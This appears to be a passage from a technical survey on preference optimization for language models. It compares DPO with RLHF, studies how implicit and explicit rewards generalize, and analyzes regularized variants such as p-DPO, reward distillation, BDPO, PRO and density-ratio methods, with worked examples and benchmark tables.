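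PPO can also train on prompts without preference pairs, since the reward model can score any response the policy generates. However, its scores on those prompts are extrapolated from the labeled prompts.

### How implicit and explicit rewards generalize

If the pairs leave the same constants free in both methods, the practical question is which method sets them better, and accuracy on new pairs tests this directly. Both responses in a new pair are normally unseen, so a table with a separate reward for each response, all starting equal, would score them equally and get 50%, counting ties as half. Any accuracy above 50% comes from parameters shared across responses.

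*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model. The experiments trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model was ahead in more than 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward had a mean drop in accuracy of 3% under these distribution shifts, with a maximum of 7%.

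They also tested two kinds of shift separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 then labeled. The explicit reward did better in both tests. However, the DPO models trained for two epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the explicit reward models for one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the difference in how the reward is computed may not explain the whole gap.

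The choice of reward mattered when Lin and colleagues used the reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons that Gemma-2B won against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The untrained model scored 5.88%.

| Reward that labels new responses | After first DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| implicit | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

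One likely reason is that a policy's implicit reward extrapolates to unseen responses in the same way as the policy. Labels from that reward therefore mostly match the policy's existing preferences, while labels from a separate reward model can differ from them.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward more closely. They trained both with the same loss on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models, with three seeds each. They computed the explicit reward with a linear layer on the network's hidden representation of the whole response, and the implicit reward from the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

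The implicit rewards did worse than the explicit ones when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit rewards did as well or better. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards rely more on the particular tokens in a response. Their analysis of training shows that raising the implicit reward of one response can leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another that has the same meaning but uses different tokens. An explicit reward depends mainly on the hidden representations, which can be similar for both responses.

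They also tested another explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Their Theorem 1 shows that a model can recognize good responses without learning to write them. An implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by at least δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in 10³⁰ attempts and δ/β is 10, the trained policy may still need about 5 × 10²⁵ attempts to produce one.

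Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia-1B on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The policy's implicit reward separated correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the separately trained reward model. Yet the policy never generated a correct route, even for the networks it had trained on. High ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a policy will write, even where the comparisons cover the relevant distinctions.

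Evidence about the policies themselves is more mixed. The original DPO paper (Rafailov and colleagues) trained policies on Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles, the same change of prompts that Lin and colleagues later used. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, although PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit prompts. With slightly more random sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%.

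Xu and colleagues later improved the implementation of PPO, with changes such as larger batches and a slowly updated reference model, and found that it then beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming. Such comparisons test the reinforcement learning stage together with the reward, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from how each method scores unseen responses.

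### The claim that the equivalence is conditional

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection to the link between the methods. They argue that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

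for every pair. The condition fails when the reference policy favors the rejected response so strongly that the reward can't overcome the KL penalty.

DPO's derivation doesn't need this condition. Suppose the reference makes B 100 times as probable as A, 75% of raters prefer A, and β = 1. The difference in rewards is log 3, so the optimal RLHF policy still makes B about 33 times as probable as A. That policy's margin is log 3, and σ(log 3) = 0.75, the share of raters who prefer A. With three labels for A and one for B, the DPO loss is lowest at the same margin, so both methods give the same odds even though the condition fails.

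Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the algebraic substitution "holds regardless of the sign". They argue that the objectives still differ because the DPO loss always pushes the margin up, without limit. The loss does so only if the labels are one-sided.

The proof assumes different labels in its two halves. The half showing that DPO and RLHF agree when the condition holds uses labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, for which the optimal RLHF policy minimizes the DPO loss. The half showing that they disagree when the condition fails uses only labels that favor the chosen response, so a larger margin lowers the loss. This happens whether or not the condition holds, so the result does not depend on the reference policy. The rewards of a model trained on the same one-sided labels would also grow without limit. The second half therefore compares DPO on one-sided labels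 with RLHF using the true rewards.

The condition describes a real problem with the RLHF objective. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that it failed for 45.5% of preference pairs. The reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69 across pairs, while the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20. Even the correction of 10 from a reward difference of 1 would be small by comparison. As Yang and colleagues also point out, even the optimal RLHF policy therefore prefers the rejected response on many pairs.

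The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), requires a larger margin on each pair, and the increase depends on the reference probabilities of the two responses. The experiments first damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it on the remaining pairs.

| Share of data used to damage the reference | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
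|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores are good evidence that a larger margin helps when the reference policy is poor. They don't show that DPO differs from RLHF, since the experiment didn't include an RLHF run. CPO also leaves the free constants undetermined, because its loss still depends on the policy only through the margins of the observed pairs.

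Elsewhere in the same paper, Yang and colleagues note a condition that does bear on the ambiguity. Agreement on individual pairs extends to the whole policy only if the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph, which they expect in datasets with reasonable coverage. As they word it, a prompt with a single pair meets this condition because the two compared responses are connected to each other, although every unseen response is still a separate component.

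## Loss terms that narrow the set of solutions

Developers can also shrink the set of policies with equal loss by adding a term to the loss. For a prompt with N possible responses and one compared pair, plain DPO leaves N − 2 free dimensions. The number left after adding a term depends on which probabilities that term acts on.

| The term acts on | What it fixes | Free dimensions left |
|---|---|---|
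| the margin of the pair (IPO's finite target, soft labels) | the odds within the pair | N − 2 |
| the probabilities of the two compared responses | also the pair's total probability | N − 3 |
| the probabilities of all responses | the whole policy | 0 |

Most published remedies belong in the middle row. They remove one free dimension from a number that can be as large as 10^94.

### A KL penalty over all responses

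The forward KL divergence removes every free constant. It is

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = average of log π_ref(y) − log π(y) over responses y drawn from π_ref.

Fisch and colleagues add the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to the DPO loss with a weight γ and call the result pessimistic DPO (p-DPO). RLHF uses the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

To prove that only one policy minimizes this sum, write the policy in terms of its logits s(y). Up to a constant, the sum is

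L(s) − γ · (sum of π_ref(y)·s(y)) + γ · log(sum of e^(s(y))).

The pairwise loss L is convex in the logits, because g is convex and each margin is a difference of two logits plus a constant. The second term is linear. The third term's second derivative in a direction u of the logits is γ times the variance of u(y) under the current policy, which is zero only if u has the same value for every response. The sum is therefore strictly convex except when the same constant is added to every logit. The softmax cancels that constant, so at most one policy minimizes the sum.

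A minimizer also exists, because L is never negative and the penalty grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero. The proof holds for DPO, IPO and SLiC with any γ > 0, including when the labels are unanimous.

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each logit is zero:

(slope of L) + γ · (π(y) − π_ref(y)) = 0.

As in gradient descent on a table, the slopes of L sum to zero over each component. The differences π(y) − π_ref(y) must therefore also sum to zero, so each component keeps the total probability it had under the reference policy. In the four-response example, A and B together keep 0.6, C keeps 0.3 and D keeps 0.1, and γ changes only the odds of A against B. When all four raters choose A and β = 1, the best margin is 1.7 for γ = 1, 3.9 for γ = 0.1 and 6.2 for γ = 0.01. Under plain DPO, the margin in this case grows without limit.

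Other penalties select other policies. As a penalty's weight goes to zero, the minimizer approaches the member of the equal-loss family with the lowest penalty. The next table shows this for a dataset with three labels for A and one for B. The last two columns give the RLHF objective J with β = 1, assuming true rewards of log 3 for A and 0 for B.

| Added term | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | π(D) | J if C and D are as good as A | J if C and D are as bad as B |
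|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| reverse KL | 0.495 | 0.082 | 0.317 | 0.106 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| likelihood of the chosen response | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (reference policy) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The reverse KL lowers the total probability of A and B from 0.6 to 0.577. Changing the odds between them adds 0.094 to the penalty per unit of probability on the pair, so this part of the penalty shrinks as the policy puts less probability there. The reverse KL isn't convex in the logits, so the uniqueness proof doesn't extend to larger penalty weights. Estimating it also normally requires samples from the current policy, whereas a developer can draw the samples for the forward KL from the fixed reference model before training.

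The likelihood term is −log π(y) for each chosen response. Once the labels have fixed the odds between A and B, this term depends only on their total probability, so minimizing it pushes that total towards one. The limit is unique, but its J is lower than the untrained reference policy's in both columns. The best possible values of J are 0.96 and 0.59.

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so p-DPO estimates the forward KL from samples, which weakens the guarantee. With K sampled responses, the penalty becomes an average of −log π(y) over those responses, which is a likelihood term. A policy stored as a lookup table and trained with this penalty would move all its probability to the sampled responses and those in the preference pairs. A language model can avoid this only because its parameters are shared, so training on the samples also affects similar text.

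Fisch and colleagues analyze a version that estimates the KL using only the two compared responses. They find that the best margin is finite, log(β/γ − 1)/β, when the chosen response's probability is held fixed. But if the probabilities of both responses can change, the same term raises their total to one, as the likelihood term does.

### Why the forward KL is the cautious choice

Fisch and colleagues derive their penalty from a different objective. Given a set S of plausible reward functions, they look for the policy with the best worst case, where the score under each reward function r in S is

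(average of r under π) − (average of r under π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is the policy closest to the reference policy in forward KL among those that are optimal for some reward function in S (Theorem 2 of the paper).

Suppose S contains every reward function that fits the four labels equally well, so that r(A) − r(B) = log 3 while r(C) and r(D) can be anything. A policy that answers C more often than the reference does can score arbitrarily badly if r(C) is very low, and one that answers C less often can fall arbitrarily far behind the reference if r(C) is very high. Only policies that keep each component's total probability the same as in the reference avoid this, and the best of them is (0.514, 0.086, 0.3, 0.1). This is a reason to prefer the forward KL when nothing is known about the unseen responses, but it isn't evidence that C and D already have the right probabilities.

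The theorem also requires S to contain all weighted averages of its members, and it can fail otherwise. For example, with two responses and a uniform reference policy, S might contain only the rewards (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The reference policy scores 0 under both rewards, but the optimal policy for each reward scores below 0 under the other, so neither optimal policy has the best worst case. A short list of separately trained reward models doesn't contain its weighted averages, so training against such a list only approximates the cautious objective.

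### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Another approach gives the policy a number to match for each pair instead of a winner. Reward distillation first trains a separate reward model r, then minimizes

average of (r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β·[f(y₁) − f(y₂)])² over pairs of responses.

Fisch and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the minimizer is the optimal RLHF policy for r if the reference policy gives every response some probability and the pairs cover every combination of two responses. Under these conditions, the loss is zero only if f(y) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, which is fixed because probabilities must sum to one. The theorem assumes nothing about how people make choices. It also requires no labels, because the reward model can score as many pairs as the developer wants before training begins.

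A connected comparison graph would also be enough here to determine a unique policy. Distillation over a broad set of pairs makes the policy unique for a given r, but the policy's quality depends on how well r extrapolates.

Distilling a reward model on the preference pairs alone does not determine a unique policy. Suppose A and B are the only pair, r(A) − r(B) = log 3, β = 1, and the reference policy makes A twice as likely as B. Then every policy with π(A) = 6π(B) has zero loss, including one that answers A or B only 0.7% of the time. Distillation does keep the margin finite, because a reward model that has stopped training gives finite scores even when the labels are unanimous. The margin can also differ from pair to pair, whereas IPO sets the same target for every pair. The loss still doesn't fix the relative probabilities of groups of responses that no pair connects. To fix them, a developer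 has to add unlabeled pairs that link the groups or add the forward KL.

Fisch and colleagues tested these ideas with deliberately biased data. They trained a reward model on the TL;DR summary comparisons and used it as an oracle to relabel every pair and score the finished models. The oracle chose the longer summary, defined as one with at least 10% more tokens, in 61% of pairs. They built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps, starting from Palm-2-XS, a small Google model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

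| Method | Reward model | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| d-DPO | one | no |
| p-DPO | none | yes |
| dp-DPO | one | yes |
| e-DPO | five, each with a different length bias | yes |

When the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, all three methods that distill a reward model beat DPO and IPO at the 1% significance level, and e-DPO was generally the best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of the pairs, d-DPO was the best and again beat DPO and IPO. p-DPO did no better than the distillation methods.

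These results only weakly support the idea that free constants caused the problem. If they had, p-DPO should have gained the most from its KL term, and d-DPO should have gained little, because it distills on the preference pairs and so leaves the constants free. Better margins are a more likely explanation. The test of p-DPO was mild, though, since γ only rose from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² during training. In e-DPO, policies trained on data that favored short summaries were often closest to the reward model with the opposite bias, which corrected for the bias in the labels. This works when the designer knows which bias to vary. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training brought no gain.

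The differences between the methods were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, e-DPO beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, d-DPO in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. e-DPO won 49.7% of its direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%, while d-DPO and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

### Terms on the two compared responses

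A cheaper remedy uses only the log-probabilities that DPO already computes. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of *C2-DPO*, add a penalty that ties the pair's probabilities to their reference values. Their logarithmic version is

λ · (f(y_w) + f(y_l))²,

which is zero when the chosen response's log-ratio rises by as much as the rejected one's falls. Another version keeps the sum π(y_w) + π(y_l) at its reference value. Either condition, combined with the best margin, gives two equations for two probabilities. They prove that, if the condition holds exactly, the chosen response becomes more probable than it was under the reference and the rejected one less.

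Asadi and colleagues compared four variants with DPO on Zephyr-7B-SFT, using 200 held-out prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, and the logarithmic variants did best. These also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and higher than other methods that aim to stop the collapse of probabilities. On Reddit summaries with GPT-J, the gain appeared at higher sampling temperatures. Asadi and colleagues also say that the best models usually raise the probability of some unseen answers, and that raising the chosen answer's probability doesn't always give the best model. The penalty doesn't affect which unseen answers become more likely.

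Cal-DPO adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls the implicit reward of every chosen response towards 1/2 and that of every rejected response towards −1/2. SPPO uses the same targets without the DPO loss. Both methods fix the absolute probabilities of the compared responses, but the targets don't depend on how strongly raters preferred one response to the other.

Adding a likelihood term to DPO (DPO+NLL) is the simplest of these changes and the hardest to balance. Cho and colleagues point out that the likelihood term's pull on the chosen response stays constant, while DPO's pull shrinks as the margin grows. With the common settings of β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the likelihood term's pull is always at least ten times as strong as DPO's. At these settings, DPO alone would make A 118,098 times as probable as B for the four labels in the example. With the likelihood term, the optimal odds are about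 3.4 to 1, close to the raters' 3 to 1 preference for A, so the added term determines nearly the whole result.

In 2024, Arka Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference policy. Otherwise the loss is the same as DPO's and leaves the same constants free. When the penalty applies, unanimous labels still allow the loss to approach zero for any fixed positive probability of the chosen response, as long as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The penalty therefore discourages low probabilities of the chosen response during training but doesn't exclude them as solutions.

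Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method of Cho and colleagues, replaces π(y_l) in the margin with the mixture

λ·π(y_l) + (1 − λ)·π_ref(y_l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)·π_ref(y_l), so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss only up to a point. Beyond that, the loss falls only if the chosen response becomes more probable. If training starts from the reference policy and the loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction (1 − λ) of its reference probability. For a prompt with a single labeled pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the loss has one minimizer, which gives the chosen response probability 1.

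BDPO is the clearest example of why a unique solution need not be a good one. In the four-response example with unanimous labels, its minimizer always answers A, for every β. Under the true rewards above, this policy has a J of 0.18, less than half the reference policy's value in either column. BDPO is useful because training stops long before it reaches this policy. In the 100-epoch run on a small part of UltraFeedback, BDPO and DPOP stayed close to the reference model, while DPO+NLL pushed the chosen responses towards probability 1.

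Cho and colleagues also compared the losses under ordinary training conditions, with Qwen2.5 models scored on IFEval and on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO leads in every column, but IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a two-point lead is about ten prompts. Each figure also comes from a single run.

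### One entry for everything unseen

Guo and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to DPO computing its KL term over only the labeled pairs, so they restore the term over every pair of responses. They prove that, if a minimizer exists, it multiplies the reference probability of every unseen response by the same factor. The factor is larger for responses that won more than they lost and smaller for those that lost more, and no constant remains free.

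The complete term is a sum over all pairs of texts, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all the unseen responses as one "hyper response" H. The probability of H is 1 minus the total probability of the labeled responses, so computing it requires no sampling. For labeled pairs, one version of PRO is the same as DPO with added ties between H and each labeled response. These ties link every labeled response to H in the comparison graph. Each tie also counts as a win in both directions, so a finite minimizer exists even when the raters were unanimous.

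The division of probability within H remains undetermined. Guo and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the total probability of H is fixed and most unseen responses start out extremely improbable. This argument is convincing when there are only four responses, but not for text. In a language model, H holds practically all the probability, and fixing its total doesn't prevent one unseen text from rising to a probability of 0.9 at the expense of the others. Like the other terms on labeled responses, PRO can restrain a language model's unseen answers only through shared parameters, by keeping the labeled texts and similar texts from losing probability.

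The evidence suggests this indirect effect is useful. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate fell sharply, while PRO's length and win rate stayed about level. They then trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In the table, PRO-P uses pairs, PRO-B uses single labeled responses as KTO does, and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses a numerical score for each response.

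| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 51.5 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 61.8 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 55.4 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 58.6 | 26.4 |
| PRO-P | 20.2 | 6.06 | 61.3 | 29.0 |
| PRO-B | 20.5 | 6.06 | 59.8 | 30.1 |

Each entry is the method's best result over several values of β, which favors methods whose scores vary more. The gain over DPO is largest on IFEval.

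In another test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic-HH and trained PRO-B on the rest. The model won only 5.6% of comparisons and produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold didn't fix this, but raising α, the weight of the restored term, from 2.5 to 17.5 lifted the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it reached with the full dataset.

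KTO doesn't compare responses in pairs, so a shared constant doesn't cancel out of its loss, but the policy can still drift. In the Pythia experiment, KTO's average answer length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.6 points.

### Density ratios and energies

Some methods train the policy toward a target distribution instead of comparing two responses. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, assume that raters would approve of a fixed share t of the reference policy's answers to any prompt. The target is p₊, the distribution of the approved answers. Because p₊ is itself a probability distribution, only one policy matches it, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

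DDRO estimates the density ratio between rejected and approved answers. With t = 1/2 and no further terms, and with z = π(y)/π_ref(y), the loss is −log z for an approved response and −log(2 − z) for a rejected one, up to a constant. In the four-response example, A is approved three times and rejected once, so its loss is lowest when 3/z = 1/(2 − z), or z = 1.5. The same calculation gives z = 0.5 for B. The minimizers therefore have π(A) = 0.6 and π(B) = 0.1, and C and D share the remaining 0.3 in any proportion. The loss on a finite dataset determines the policy only on the labeled responses, although the population loss determines all of it.

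Higuchi and Suzuki add a KL penalty to keep the model from forgetting its earlier abilities, but they estimate it from the same labeled responses, so it doesn't constrain the model on other responses. Training was unstable until they wrapped the loss in a function that damps large values. With Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, their method, DDRO, matched or beat KTO on four of five benchmarks, and it performed about as well as DPO or slightly better when trained on DPO's pairs split into single responses.

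The instability arises because the ratio of rejected to approved probability has no upper limit when some answers are almost always rejected. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the damping function also invalidates DDRO's convergence guarantee. They instead estimate p₊/π_ref, which cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the approved share. Their loss raises an approved response only until its probability reaches 1/α times the reference value, so a larger α keeps the policy closer to the reference and they can drop the KL penalty. On the example with α = 1/2, it gives the same 0.6 and 0.1 as DDRO and also leaves the split between C and D undetermined. They report that the method is effective with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

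This loss also connects density ratios to energy-based models, which give each response an unnormalized score and divide it by a normalizer, the sum of the scores over all responses. DPO uses the ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation, in which the normalizer cancels. The binary form trains a classifier to tell whether a single response came from the data or from a known noise distribution. The classifier's output depends on the response's absolute probability, so the normalizer doesn't cancel. The loss of Takahashi and colleagues has this binary form, with π_ref as the noise distribution. NCA, the method in the Mistral comparison, also classifies single responses. Keeping the normalizer fixes the absolute probabilities of the responses used in training, but a finite sample still leaves the probabilities of other responses undetermined.

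The methods that fix the level of the labeled responses set it at quite different values. The table applies them to the four-response example with three labels for A and one for B. J is calculated with the remaining probability split between C and D in their reference proportions, although none of these losses requires that. The KTO row uses the simplified loss from Higuchi and Suzuki, without its regularization terms.

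| Method | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) + π(D) | J if C and D are as good as A | J if C and D are as bad as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-3DPO, fixed sum | 0.514 | 0.086 | 0.400 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| PRO-P, weak ties | 0.573 | 0.096 | 0.331 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| density ratio, approved share 1/2 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic | 0.693 | 0.115 | 0.192 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| KTO, simplified | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

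The first four rows have the same odds of A against B and the same DPO loss. The last two columns rank these rows in opposite orders, and the labels don't determine which column is right. PRO-P with weak ties happens to divide the probability the same way as gradient descent on a table. KTO moves all the probability to A even though a quarter of the raters preferred B, because its simplified loss always falls as more probability moves to the majority's choice.

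Statistical consistency, the guarantee that more data leads to the right policy, doesn't solve the problem for text either. Both density-ratio papers bound the average of (π(y) − p₊(y))² over approved responses. The DDRO bound also contains 1/m², where m is the smallest probability of any approved response, so it is extremely large for long texts. Takahashi and colleagues remove that factor, but for text the error they bound is tiny even when the policy is bad. If no approved response has a probability above 10⁻⁶⁰ under p₊, a policy that never produces any of them has an error of at most 10⁻¹²⁰.
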